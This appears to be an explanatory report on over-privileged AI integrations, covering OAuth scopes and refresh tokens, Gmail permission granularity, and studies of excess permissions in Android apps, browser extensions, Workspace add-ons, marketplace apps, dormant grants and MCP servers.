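# Why AI integrations ask for more account access than they need

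## How an AI product gets access to an account

An AI integration is an AI product connected to a user's account on another service, such as an assistant that reads a mailbox, a scheduling tool that edits a calendar, or a coding tool that opens a company's code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, both general-purpose chatbots, can also connect to a user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. An integration needs permission from the service that holds the account. Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. AI integrations are often over-privileged, meaning they hold or request more than that, and they often keep their access long after the user has stopped using them.

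Many AI products connect to accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act in their account on another without sharing a password. How much access a product gets, and for how long, depends on a few choices made during this process.

### The request and the consent screen

Suppose a developer makes an assistant that summarises a Gmail inbox. The developer registers it with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the assistant whenever it requests access. When a user presses "Connect Gmail", the assistant opens a Google page in the browser and sends a set of parameters with the request. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* lists these parameters, which include the client ID, the address to which Google should send its response, and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or editing calendar events. The developer chooses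 the scopes, and the user cannot replace a broad scope with a narrower one.

Google signs the user in if necessary, then shows a consent screen with the product's name and a summary of the scopes it requests. If the product requests several kinds of data, the user gets tick boxes and can, for example, allow the calendar but refuse the mail. If it requests a single data scope and nothing else, there is no tick box, as Google's *How to handle granular permissions* explains, and the user allows or refuses the whole request. Either way, the user cannot refuse part of a scope. One Gmail scope covers reading, drafting and sending, so a user who wants the product only to read mail has to accept all three or go without the product.

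If the user agrees, Google sends an authorization code to the return address, and the assistant exchanges the code for its credentials. The reply also lists the scopes the user granted. The list may omit some of the scopes requested, and Google tells developers to check it and turn off any features that depend on a missing scope.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The assistant now holds an access token, a credential that it attaches to every call to Gmail. The token works only for the granted scopes. In Google's example, a token issued for Google Calendar does not give access to the user's contacts. An access token usually lasts one hour, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. The short lifetime matters because anyone who intercepts an ordinary access token can use it.

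An access token that lasts an hour is enough for a product to summarise the morning's mail while the user watches. A product that prepares a digest at six in the morning needs longer-lasting access, so it uses a refresh token. It sends this token to Google and gets a new access token back, with no consent screen and no user present. Developers of web products have to ask for a refresh token by setting the request to "offline", since the default is "online". Desktop programs always receive one, whether or not they work in the background.

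A refresh token cannot widen what the user agreed to. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) separates the user's authorization from the tokens that a platform issues under it. An app can use a refresh token only to get new access tokens within an existing authorization. The document is a Google engineer's working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standard. It notes that OAuth has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire. The standard describes them only as "typically long-lasting", which leaves the decision to each platform.

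Watson reports that many platforms have since shortened how long access lasts, partly because indefinite access to mail or health data seemed too sensitive. Under the draft, platforms would tell a product how long the user's authorization lasts and how long the product may leave its refresh token unused. In the draft's example, a user grants ten days of access on a platform that requires the product to exchange the token at least every seven days. A product that waits eight days loses the token, even though the user's permission has two days left.

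Google's refresh tokens ordinarily carry no end date. Several events can end one:

- The user revokes the product's access in their Google account settings.
- The product revokes its own token. Google describes this as important when a user unsubscribes or removes the app, but the developer has to build it.
- The user changes their password, if the token covers Gmail. Scripts written in Apps Script, Google's own scripting tool, are exempt.
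- The product leaves the token unused for six months, as Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?* notes. (Nylas sells software for connecting products to email.)
- The product collects more than 100 refresh tokens for the same account, at which point the oldest stops working.
- The user granted access for a limited period, an option that exists only in select Google products.

Products still in Google's testing mode are a special case, and their tokens generally last seven days.

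The six-month rule clears out connections to products that have shut down, but it can miss connections that users have abandoned because it depends on the product's activity, not the user's. Nango, a company that sells integration software, advises developers to use each token at least every few days so that it never reaches the limit. This is reasonable, since a lapsed token breaks the product for a paying customer, but it also keeps a connection active for somebody who last opened the assistant two years ago.

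### What the Gmail scopes allow

Google classifies its scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. Restricted scopes give access to the most sensitive data and require extra review. Most of the scopes an email assistant might request are restricted.

| Scope | What it allows | What it leaves out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Seeing labels and headers, such as sender and subject | Message text, attachments, searching | Restricted |
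| gmail.readonly | Reading all messages and settings | Any change, drafting, sending | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Sending messages | Reading anything | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts, sending | Reading received mail | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Reading, drafting, sending, labelling, moving to trash | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash | Restricted |
| mail.google.com (full access) | All of the above, and permanent deletion | Nothing in the mailbox | Restricted |

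An AI product that summarises emails needs Gmail's gmail.readonly scope, because the metadata scope withholds the text of messages. The metadata scope also rules out search queries, according to Google's *Method* page for listing messages, though it would suit a product that checks whether emails have bounced. The gmail.readonly scope gives the product access to every message in the mailbox, including those from ten years ago, even though the user may care only about this week's. Gmail has no scope for a single label, sender or month. The closest alternative is a set of scopes for add-ons, which run inside Gmail and can view messages only while they are running. Google Drive has a narrower scope, drive.file, which covers only the files that a user opens or creates with the product.

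A product that only sends needs gmail.send, and with that scope it cannot read a word of the mailbox.

Google's reference page for the method that creates Gmail drafts lists three scopes that allow it: gmail.compose, gmail.modify and full access. All three also permit sending. A developer who wants an assistant to write drafts but leave sending to the user therefore cannot ask for drafting access alone in an ordinary Gmail request. The product will hold a credential that could send mail, even if the company promises not to use it that way. Most drafting assistants also have to read the message they are answering. The developer can combine gmail.readonly with gmail.compose, or request gmail.modify alone, which adds the power to relabel and trash mail but puts one item on the consent screen instead of two.

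Full access to a Gmail account is rarely justified. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* reserves it for products that must delete mail immediately and permanently. But it is also the only scope that works with IMAP and SMTP, the older protocols many mail programs rely on. A summariser built on IMAP therefore has to request permission to erase the mailbox, unless its developer follows Google's instruction to rebuild it on the newer Gmail API.

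The large assistants ask for broad access to accounts, though less than full access. OpenAI lists gmail.modify as the Gmail scope that ChatGPT requests, and calendar.events as the calendar scope. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, observes that the calendar scope allows more than viewing and that ChatGPT asks for read-only access only to contacts. An assistant that offers to search, draft, send and tidy up mail needs roughly what gmail.modify provides, but a user who only asks for summaries could manage with gmail.readonly. Any measured rate of excess therefore depends on whether researchers judge need by the product's features or by what people do with them.

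### Three kinds of excess

**Unrelated permissions** have nothing to do with the product's purpose, such as a mail summariser asking for the user's fitness data. Requests for access to support features that a developer hopes to build later are similar, and Google's reviewers reject those.

**Overbroad permissions** serve the product's purpose but allow more than the task needs. For example, a summariser with the gmail.modify permission can send mail, though it has no reason to. Sometimes the developer could have requested a narrower permission, but in other cases the platform doesn't offer one, so an app that only needs to draft emails also gets permission to send them.

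**Persistent access** continues after the user stops using the product, until it expires or somebody revokes it. This access can be excessive even if its scope was originally right. For example, a summariser in daily use needs permission to read mail, but it no longer needs that permission if the user moves to a competitor and forgets to disconnect it.

Some kinds of excess access are easier for an outsider to find than others. A request for unrelated data is often visible on the consent screen. To show that a scope is too broad, a researcher has to compare the operations it allows with those the product performs. Access that continues after someone stops using the product shows up only in records of when people last used it, which the developer and the platform hold.

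Least privilege concerns what a credential would permit if the product malfunctioned or someone stole the token. A company's promise about how its product behaves doesn't change that. Anthropic, for instance, states that Claude reads connected Google data only when a request calls for it and retrieves the minimum needed. If Claude works as described, that limits how much data moves from day to day.

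### Who sets the default

The developer makes the most visible choices behind a consent screen: which scopes to request, whether to ask for offline access, and when to ask. Google's *Best Practices* recommend waiting until the user picks a feature that needs the data. In another of Google's examples, an app should request calendar access when the user presses "Add to Calendar". A developer can still request every scope at the first sign-in, in which case the user sees them all before trying anything.

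Developers choose from the scopes that the platform defines. Google decided to put drafting and sending email in one scope, to offer no scope for a single mail folder, and to give ordinary refresh tokens no expiry date. It also gave users tick boxes for choosing which scopes to grant.

For work accounts, the employer's settings also affect what a product can access. An administrator of Google Workspace, the business version of Google's services, can block a product's scopes until the organisation approves them, and employees who try to connect before then will see an error message. An administrator can also mark a product as "Trusted". Employees then see no tick boxes and can only grant everything the product asked for or nothing, so they may be unable to share their calendar without also sharing their mail. Before adding new Google actions to ChatGPT on 15 June 2026, OpenAI asked Workspace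 administrators to confirm that ChatGPT was trusted or had approval for the extra scopes.

Some of ChatGPT's Outlook actions need approval from whoever administers Entra, Microsoft's identity system. OpenAI adds a separate control inside ChatGPT, where the employer enables each action individually. This control limits what ChatGPT will do, but an employer may have granted the Microsoft permission for an action that it keeps switched off in ChatGPT.

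AI companies sometimes give the employer no choice of scopes. When an administrator connects Gmail to Claude Tag, a version of Claude that a team shares in its channels, "there are no scopes to choose", according to Anthropic's documentation. Anyone in a channel with the connection can ask Claude to read anything the connected account can access. The administrator can still narrow access by connecting a dedicated account and sharing only selected folders and calendars with it.

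### MCP, phones and browser extensions

Many AI products now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and using tools and data. MCP's authorization rules are optional and build on OAuth, so connections to services that adopt them also use scopes and tokens.

A phone app requests access to data and features such as location, the camera or the contact list through the operating system. On current phones, the request usually appears when the app first needs the data, and the user can withdraw permission in the settings. A browser extension declares which websites it may read and alter, possibly all of them, and the browser typically warns the user at installation. Both kinds of permission apply to software on the user's device and end when the user removes that software. With OAuth, however, the developer's server can hold the refresh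 token, so an email assistant's token keeps working after the user deletes the app from their phone, unless the developer has arranged to revoke it.

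## Excess permissions in phone apps and browser extensions

Researchers know more about excess permissions in phone apps and browser extensions than in AI integrations, because anyone can inspect a program that runs on their own device. The program's package contains the developer's list of declared permissions and the code that uses them. An email assistant usually runs on its developer's server, where outsiders cannot see the code.

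In most of the studies below, between a third and two thirds of programs declared at least one permission they did not appear to use. Many of these figures are old, and the studies used different tests for whether a program needed a permission.

### Counting unused permissions

Researchers usually find excess permissions through static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. An Android app reaches the camera or the contact list by calling operating system functions, and the system checks that the app has the required permission before responding. Researchers first map which functions need which permissions. They then list the functions an app calls, look up the permissions those calls require, and compare these with the permissions the developer declared.

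An imaginary receipt-scanning app declares five permissions: camera, internet, contacts, location and microphone. Its code contains one call that takes a photograph, one that uploads it, and one that looks up a colleague's email address in the phone's contacts. According to the map, these calls need the camera, internet and contacts permissions. Nothing in the code needs location or the microphone, so those two permissions are excess and the app counts as over-privileged.

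This count can be too low. Suppose the developer removed the button for the email feature but left the code behind. Users can no longer trigger the contacts lookup, so the app doesn't need the contacts permission. The tool still finds the call in the code and treats the permission as necessary, so it reports two excess permissions when there are three.

The count of excess permissions can also be too high. Some programs assemble the name of a function while they are running, a technique called reflection. If the receipt app fetches the user's location this way, the tool may miss the call and wrongly report the location permission as excess.

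Even a perfect count of unused permissions would miss those that an app uses but that are broader than its purpose requires. The receipt app needs one email address, but the contacts permission gives it the whole address book. Static analysis shows only that the app uses the permission, so it would not flag it as excessive. Nor would it flag a mail summariser's single permission to read, send and relabel messages, as long as the summariser read some mail.

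### Android apps

Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, but its documentation listed the permission requirements of only 78 functions. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues therefore had to work out for themselves which permissions each function required. They altered Android to log every permission check, then ran tests that called as many functions as possible. They covered about 85% of the functions available to apps and found 1,259 that required a permission.

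They then wrote a tool called Stowaway to compare apps against the map. They sampled 940 apps from a larger set downloaded in October 2010, which consisted mostly of the most popular free apps. The test favoured developers by counting a permission as needed if any operation Stowaway detected in the app's code might require it. Of the 900 apps analysed automatically, Stowaway flagged 323, or 35.8%, as requesting permissions they didn't need.

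Felt and colleagues checked the other 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in 18 of them, and 39 of those permissions, in 17 apps, were unnecessary, so the false-alarm rate was 7%. Reflection probably made the tool less reliable elsewhere. Stowaway flagged 53% of the apps that contained reflective calls it could not follow, compared with 33% of the rest, and Felt and colleagues suspected that false alarms explained part of the gap. They did not measure how many unnecessary permissions Stowaway missed, and the tool did not exclude unreachable code.

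Over-privileged apps usually had only a few unnecessary permissions: 56% had one, and 94% had four or fewer. The most common was permission to check the phone's network connection, which 16% of these apps requested without needing it. The camera permission was unnecessary in 6% of them. The researchers took this pattern as a sign that most developers were trying to request the right permissions but making mistakes.

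An unused permission is still a security risk. *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (2014) points out that malicious code injected into an app can use any permission the app has declared, including those the app itself never uses.

### Growth from version to version

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) examined whether apps accumulate permissions as they age. It covered 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, with at least three years of history for each app. Over that time, developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android itself explained fewer than 3% of these additions and removals. About two thirds of the increases included at least one permission in Android's "dangerous" class, which covers personal data and sensitive features of the phone.

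More permissions do not necessarily mean more excess, since an app may have gained features that need them. Wei and colleagues therefore ran Stowaway on every version:

| Change over the app's history | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Over-privileged at the start and at the end | 25.2% |
| Became over-privileged | 19.6% |
| Stopped being over-privileged | 11.6% |

By these figures, the over-privileged share rose from about 37% to 45%. Part of the rise may come from the tool, Stowaway. Felt and colleagues had mapped Android 2.2, and the next version added a permission to use NFC, the short-range radio behind contactless payment. NFC was among the five permissions most often added by apps that became over-privileged. If Wei and colleagues used the original map, Stowaway would have counted NFC as unnecessary in every app that asked for it. I would put more weight on the count of additions and removals,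 which does not depend on the map.

 

Taylor and Martinovic (2016) later measured growth in dangerous permissions across a much larger sample, using quarterly snapshots of the Google Play store over a year. In each quarter, 13.8% of updated apps, or roughly 30,000, requested additional dangerous permissions. The snapshots record which permissions apps request, but not which they use, so they cannot show how many of the additions were excessive.

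### What later Android studies found

Later studies often reported higher rates of excess permissions. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared Google's store with Chinese app stores, again by matching declared permissions against calls in the code. It classed about 65% of the Google Play apps and about 82% of the apps in the Chinese stores as over-privileged. In two of the Chinese stores, the figure was above 95%. The most common number of unused permissions was three.

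The figures of 36% in 2011 and 65% in 2018 are not evidence of a trend, because the samples and the maps both changed. If a map omits a function that requires a permission, any app that requests the permission to call that function appears over-privileged. *NatiDroid* (2021) tested two earlier maps and found that about 96% of apps appeared over-privileged under each. It identified some of those results as false alarms by using a new map that also covers the parts of Android written in other programming languages.

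Android has also changed since 2011, when users granted an app every permission it listed by installing it. Since Android 6, apps have had to request permissions that Android classes as dangerous while they are running. An app that declares the microphone permission but never requests it doesn't get it. *DPerm* (2017) found 24 apps that still declared permissions they did not use after their developers had moved to the new system. These apps have excess permissions only on older versions of Android. In 14 of them, the unused permission belonged to the same group as one the app did use. Android shows users only the groups, so the extra permission would not have changed what they saw.

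The older percentages show how often developers at the time declared more permissions than their code used. On a current phone, an unused declaration of a dangerous permission gives an app much less access than it did in 2011.

### Browser extensions

A Chrome extension declares which websites it may read and change and which browser functions it requests, such as reading cookies or monitoring network traffic.

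*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) gives an early count of excess permissions. It compares the permissions each Chrome extension declared with the calls in its background scripts, the only scripts that Chrome allowed to use its core functions. It leaves out permissions that nobody could abuse. Almost half the extensions asked for more permissions than they used. Most of these had one or two extra, but 192 had at least four.

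Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, applied a similar test to most of the Chrome Web Store. They downloaded 136,018 extensions in December 2019 and counted one as potentially over-privileged if it declared any permission whose functions did not appear in its code. That described 80,470 of them, or 59.2%. Some of the unused permissions were powerful:

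- 18,991 extensions declared the cookies permission, and 12,174 of those did not use it.
- 15,602 declared permission to observe web requests, and 10,667 did not use it.
- 3,139 had an unused permission to manage the user's other extensions, which includes removing them.

The word "potentially" matters because the researchers could not follow heavily disguised code, code fetched from elsewhere, or code that an extension generates as it runs. Up to 24% of the extensions had a setting that permits such generated code. The researchers checked 662 extensions by hand, but mainly to confirm that their software had read the files correctly. They also counted permissions that an extension lists as optional, which it may never ask the user to grant.

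Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues also lowered the 59.2% figure by passing any extension whose only permissions were website addresses. An extension could ask to read every page the user visits, work on just one site, and still count as compliant. Page access is the permission that matters most for an AI assistant in the browser, and the figure doesn't measure whether that access is excessive.

Judging whether an extension's permissions are too broad requires some idea of what the extension is for. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) gives the example of an extension that translates a page the user has chosen. The most obvious way to build it requires far more permission than other designs that would serve many users equally well. Because the extension does use the broad permission, a search for unused permissions would not flag it. The paper instead proposes comparing each program with others that do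 the same job. If most translators work without a permission, one that requests it deserves a closer look.

*An Android Application Risk Evaluation Framework Based on Minimum Permission Set Identification* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that estimates the minimum permissions a phone app needs. The tool bases its estimate on the app's description and on similar apps, then refines it by analysing the code. The researchers tried it on 16,343 popular apps. Comparing an app with similar ones can't reveal excess permissions that those apps share. If every mail assistant requests permission to send mail, the request looks normal even for those that only summarise it.

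More recent studies of the Chrome Web Store have mostly examined other questions. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) examined 101,414 extensions collected in 2022 and found 4,169 that could read the contents of any request the browser sends, which can include a password the user has just typed. Nineteen of these had at least 500,000 users each. The study counted extensions that had this ability, whether or not they needed it. *AXECC* (Clarke, Mehrnezhad and Toreini, 2026) analysed 21,000 extensions for their effects on web tracking and accessibility.

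The store has also changed a great deal since 2019, so the 59.2% figure may no longer describe the extensions on offer. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025. Its archive data listed another 216,299 as removed, 72% of them with no published reason.

### AI assistants in the browser

AI browser assistants are extensions that add a chatbot to whatever page the user has open. An assistant that offers to summarise any page must be able to read any page, including those behind a login.

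In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten of the most popular AI browser assistants, from Sider, with four million installations, to one named Copilot, with 30,000. They measured what the assistants sent, which static analysis cannot do. They installed each one on a dedicated laptop, passed its traffic through a program that could decrypt it, and visited 20 websites. Ten were public, such as news sites and Wikipedia, and ten were private, including a mailbox, a university health portal, a bank and the US tax authority's site. On each site, the researchers asked the assistant to summarize the page and then answer a question about it.

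Nine of the ten assistants generated their answers through their developers' servers, while the tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent its requests straight to ChatGPT. The assistant Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, and Merlin, MaxAI, Monica and ChatGPT for Google also extracted page contents on every site. The collected data included whole email threads and, on the health portal, enough information to answer questions about a patient's medical history. Only Merlin collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax site.

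Much of this is hard to call excess, because the researchers had asked for a summary each time and an assistant cannot summarise a page without its text. None of the ten assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking when the user was not using them, although Sider and Copilot responded automatically to Google searches. However, the assistants' permissions allowed far more observation than the audit detected.

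It is harder to find a need for the form entries, or for the data that went to analytics companies:

| Assistant | Page data it collected | What it sent to an analytics service |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Page contents, form entries, Google search results | The user's query, chat and user identifiers (Google) |
| Sider | Page contents, Google search results | Chat and user identifiers (Google) |
| TinaMind | Part of the page, mainly what was on screen | Chat and user identifiers (Google) |
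| Harpa | The full page | The page's address (Mixpanel) |
| MaxAI | Page contents | The page's address (Mixpanel) |

Harpa's page in the Chrome Web Store stated "we do not collect or sell userdata", which the traffic contradicted.

Two of the assistants worked with less access. Perplexity's extension sent the page's address to the company's server, which fetched the page itself. The server had no access to the user's logins, so it could not see or summarize private pages. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. An assistant therefore needs to read private pages only if its users want help with them, and a developer can wait until then to ask for access.

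Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a wealthy young man in southern California with an interest in horses, and later asked the assistants about him. Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot appeared to recall all five details after he revealed them in searches. But Sider and Monica had already guessed his age group and interest in horses in a control test, before he revealed anything. The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT for Google and Copilot, which gave few or no such answers in the control. All of these results are for versions from early 2025 or earlier.

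The well-known writing tools Grammarly and QuillBot also have wide access. Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the web, studied AI-powered Chrome extensions in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*, both tools collected website content and personal communications. Both required activeTab, which gives temporary access to the current tab, and a scripting permission for inserting code into pages. Incogni thought neither was likely to be malicious but ranked both high for privacy risk because they have broad access and many users.

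Some AI extensions are malicious from the start. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analysed 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between January and mid-September 2025 and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones, just under 3%. Employers have reason to care, since 99% of enterprise users have at least one browser extension of any kind, according to LayerX's *The AI Tool in Your Browser Is Probably the Biggest Security Risk*. That figure is based on data from over a million devices, though LayerX sells security software for this problem.

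Some companies now build the assistant into the browser itself. Perplexity's Comet, for example, includes an agent that can carry out tasks on websites. A browser handles every page the user opens, so researchers have no declared list of sites to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety information that developers publish about their agents, places Comet in its highest band for autonomy. Once a user starts a task, Comet proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent requires for sensitive operations. The index found no documented third-party testing of Comet.

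## Excess access in connected apps and AI integrations

Researchers compare phone apps' permissions with their code, but they can rarely do this for connected apps. Some have instead used app marketplaces, which show each app's purpose and the scopes it requests. Others have used employers' records of which apps hold access and when they last used it. Many MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data to AI products through the Model Context Protocol, have public code that researchers can examine.

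One audit found excess permissions in 23% of the marketplace listings it examined, and an academic study of Google Workspace add-ons found them in 56%. The two used different tests of whether an app needed a permission. Only one of the datasets compares AI apps with other apps, and it shows no sign that AI apps hold sensitive permissions more often.

### Google Workspace add-ons

Add-ons are small programs that run inside Gmail, Google Docs, Google Sheets and similar products, often in a panel beside the user's document. *Analyzing Excessive Permission Requests in Google Workspace Add-ons*, by Wan, Yan and colleagues, examined 3,756 of them. The study is undated, but its data probably come from around 2023. It counts a permission as excessive if the developer could remove it without affecting the add-on's normal functions.

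The researchers had source code for only 228 add-ons. For most of the others, they wrote software that installed the add-on, pressed its buttons and recorded the resulting pages. The software also collected text from the developer's description, screenshots and demonstration videos. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether this text implied a need for each permission. For example, a button labelled "send an email" implies that the add-on needs permission to send mail.

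To check the results, three annotators tried 100 add-ons by hand and found excess permissions in 66. The software flagged 61 of those and none of the other 34. Across the whole collection it flagged 2,091 add-ons, or 56%. The true share may be slightly higher, since the software missed five add-ons in the check and wrongly flagged none.

The most common excess permission was deletion. About 40% of the add-ons could delete the user's files or other data without offering any feature that did so. About 20% could see data they did not need, and 17% could edit it. The rates also varied widely between Google products:

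| Add-ons for | Number studied | Share with excess permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Slides | 274 | 82% |
| Google Sheets | 1,414 | 77% |
| Google Forms | 171 | 76% |
| Google Docs | 566 | 75% |
| Google Calendar | 167 | 41% |
| Gmail | 430 | 26% |

The figure for Gmail may be low because Gmail offers more scopes to choose from. For an email assistant, Gmail's 26% is a better guide than the overall 56%.

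Wan and colleagues inspected 50 of the flagged add-ons to find the causes of their excess access. Some had more than one. In 30, Google had bundled a permission the add-on needed with others it didn't. In 20, the permission covered more data than the task required. In 12, the developer had requested a permission the add-on didn't need. One of these 12, a navigation tool for Google Slides, also requested permission to see, edit, create and delete all the user's Google Docs documents.

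If those 50 cases are typical, developers made avoidable requests in about a quarter of the flagged add-ons, or around 13% of all add-ons. The sample is small, and the estimate may understate the developers' share. For example, Zoom's Gmail add-on needed only the subject line of an email. The paper attributes its excess access to Google, on the grounds that no permission covers subject lines alone, but Gmail's metadata scope gives access to subject lines without the message text. The paper also reports that around two thirds of add-ons requested every permission on all of a user's files, although Google offered an option limited to the files in use. Some of those add-ons will have needed all the files, but most probably didn't.

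### Marketplace listings on Google and GitHub

Offroad, which sells AI agents for managing access to business systems, published an audit of connected apps when it launched in June 2026. The audit, summarized in Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*, covered 1,595 listings on the Google Workspace Marketplace and 1,295 on the GitHub Marketplace, where programmers find tools to connect to their code.

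Of these 2,890 apps, 677 requested at least one permission beyond their stated function. These apps make up 23% of the listings but about 41% of installations (at least 1.82 billion of 4.39 billion). Both installation totals are lower bounds, because the marketplaces round their counts to figures such as "1M+". The totals also count installations rather than people, so one person with five apps is counted five times.

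A Gmail auto-responder with 60,000 users had permission to access Drive, Docs and Calendar as well as Gmail. Another app, which saves files from web addresses to Google Drive and has more than 3.8 million installations, had permission to see, edit, create and delete every file in the user's Drive. The narrower drive.file scope seems enough, since the app creates the files itself.

Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security how the flagged apps divided between overbroad and unrelated permissions:

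| Marketplace | Related to the app's function but too broad | Unrelated to its function |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | About 90% | About 10% |
| GitHub | About 60% | About 40% |

These shares cover only the flagged apps. Based on them, a Workspace user who checks only whether a request makes sense for the product would miss most of the excess access. For example, an app that saves files to Drive has an obvious reason to ask for Drive access, but the user has to notice that it asked for access to the whole Drive.

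SiliconANGLE's *Offroad launches with $7M to automate identity security with AI agents* (2026) reports a larger figure from the same audit, saying that roughly one app in three had serious concerns that "a careful analyst would likely reject". This figure refers to 918 apps, but 241 of them had no excess permissions and Offroad flagged them for other reasons, such as a publisher whose website had gone offline.

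Offroad has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Neither news report explains how the company decided which permissions an app needed, or gives an error rate like the one in the academic study. A short marketplace description could make a legitimate permission look excessive by leaving out the feature that uses it.

Offroad also disagrees with Wan and colleagues about the cause. Shteyn said that in many Workspace cases a narrower scope existed but the app did not use it, while Wan and colleagues attributed most of the excess to Google's permissions. Part of the difference is probably in how they counted. Wan and colleagues judged each operation separately, so they flagged an add-on that edits spreadsheets but never deletes them, even though Google has no scope for editing alone. Offroad counted some such cases, but Shteyn described them as a minority. Offroad also flagged a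 much smaller share of apps, which suggests that it counted less of the unavoidable excess.

### Access that nobody is using

Marketplace listings show what access an app requests, but not whether anyone still uses the app. Material Security, which sells software for protecting Google Workspace accounts, has records of both from its customers. The company's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers nearly 100,000 connections to 22,332 apps at 21 organisations.

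| Finding | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Held at least one restricted scope | 5,461 | 24.5% |
| No recorded use in the past 90 days | About 10,500 | 47.2% |
| No recorded use in the past 180 days | 5,752 | 25.8% |
| Had past users but no current ones | 1,064 | 4.8% |

Material Security did not compare each app's permissions with its function, so its data, including the 24.5% figure, cannot show how many apps had more access than they needed. Even a product that only summarises email needs a restricted scope, and the company acknowledges that many of these apps need the access they have.

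The dormancy figures are better evidence of excess, because an app that nobody has used for three months seldom needs to keep reading a mailbox, though a tool that a company uses once a year for its accounts might. Apps with no current users are a clearer case. Of these 1,064 apps, 463 held sensitive or restricted scopes. Material Security introduces this group as apps with live tokens for "users who no longer exist", but it also includes apps whose users changed roles or lost interest.

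The number of dormant apps that could still access an account is less certain. According to the summary, the authorization was intact in every case, and tokens expire only after someone revokes them or the account becomes inactive. But Google also expires refresh tokens that go unused for six months. The summary doesn't define use. If Material measured use by the app's activity, many of the 5,752 apps in the 180-day group may have had an authorization on record but no working token. If it measured use by people, an app could have kept its token valid by using it in the background. The 47.2% is therefore best read as the share of apps with unused authorizations, some of which may no longer work.

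Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* presents the same research with some different figures. It refers to 20 organisations instead of 21 and gives the dormant share as 51.5%. It also applies the 24.5% restricted share to grants (individual users' authorizations), while the summary applies it to apps. An app with 500 users has 500 grants, so the two dormancy figures could both be correct, but it would be a coincidence for the restricted share to be identical by both measures. The figure for apps is safer to use because it matches the published count of 5,461.

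Counting grants gives a better idea of how much access is outstanding. Of the 4,335 grants with full Gmail access, 1,526 (about 35%) were dormant. One of the unused products was Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant that shut down on 27 March 2026. It still had high-level access to calendars and staff directories through dozens of business accounts.

The 21 organisations were Material's customers, not a random sample of employers, and they differed greatly in size. The median organisation had 1,760 grants, while the largest had 14,337, around a seventh of the total. A few large customers could therefore have strongly influenced the results.

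### AI apps compared with other apps

In Material's data, public AI apps were slightly less likely than public apps overall to hold sensitive or restricted scopes. Of the 356 public apps that Material classed as AI and automation, 181 (51%) held such scopes, compared with 53.4% of all public apps. The report's web page lists the AI figure among its main findings, in effect as more than 50%, without the slightly higher overall figure.

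The gap of about two and a half percentage points is too small to show that AI apps ask for less. With 356 apps, chance alone could move the AI figure by about five points in either direction. The data also don't support the claim that AI apps are more likely to hold sensitive access.

These figures don't show whether AI apps hold more excess access. They count an app once whether it holds one sensitive scope or ten, and whether or not it needs them. The AI category also covers very different products. An AI image generator may use a Google account only for signing in, while an AI email assistant needs to read the mailbox. If many AI apps are like the image generator, they could lower the average and hide broad requests by the assistants. A better test would compare AI email assistants with conventional email apps that do the same job, and check each permission against the features that use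 it.

Offroad's audit doesn't settle the question either. It found 49 AI apps with broad write access and at least 81.6 million installations between them, but Help Net Security does not report how many AI apps the audit covered, so there is no rate to compare. Offroad also treats an AI app's write access as a warning sign in itself, so the 49 may include products that need it, such as an assistant that sends replies.

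Older studies of connected apps will have included few of today's AI products. Material Security first saw 325 of the 356 AI apps it counted (91%) on or after 1 January 2024. The company says these apps arrived within 16 months, but its report came out nearly 30 months after that date.

Agents, AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, may plausibly request broader access than conventional apps. A conventional app has a fixed list of features, while an agent's tasks depend on what users ask. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cited this as a reason for letting developers mark some scopes as optional. Agents request access for everything they might do, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026). This is Cloudflare's account of the problem it set out to solve, and nobody has yet measured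 how much the variety of possible tasks adds to the scopes that agents request.

The same permission can also carry a different risk in an AI product. A conventional mail app sends a message when the user clicks a button or sets a rule, while an AI app may itself choose what to send and to whom. The consent screen looks the same for both.

### MCP servers

An MCP server gives an AI product tools, such as file search or database queries. The server holds whatever credentials those tools need. It can run on the user's computer or remotely.

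The clearest measurement of excess permissions in MCP comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studied database access. It started with 10,862 MCP servers and found 254 with available code that connected to a common type of database. These servers use a database username and password, not OAuth scopes. *MAP* compared the access that each server's setup instructions called for with the operations in its code, sorting both into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database.

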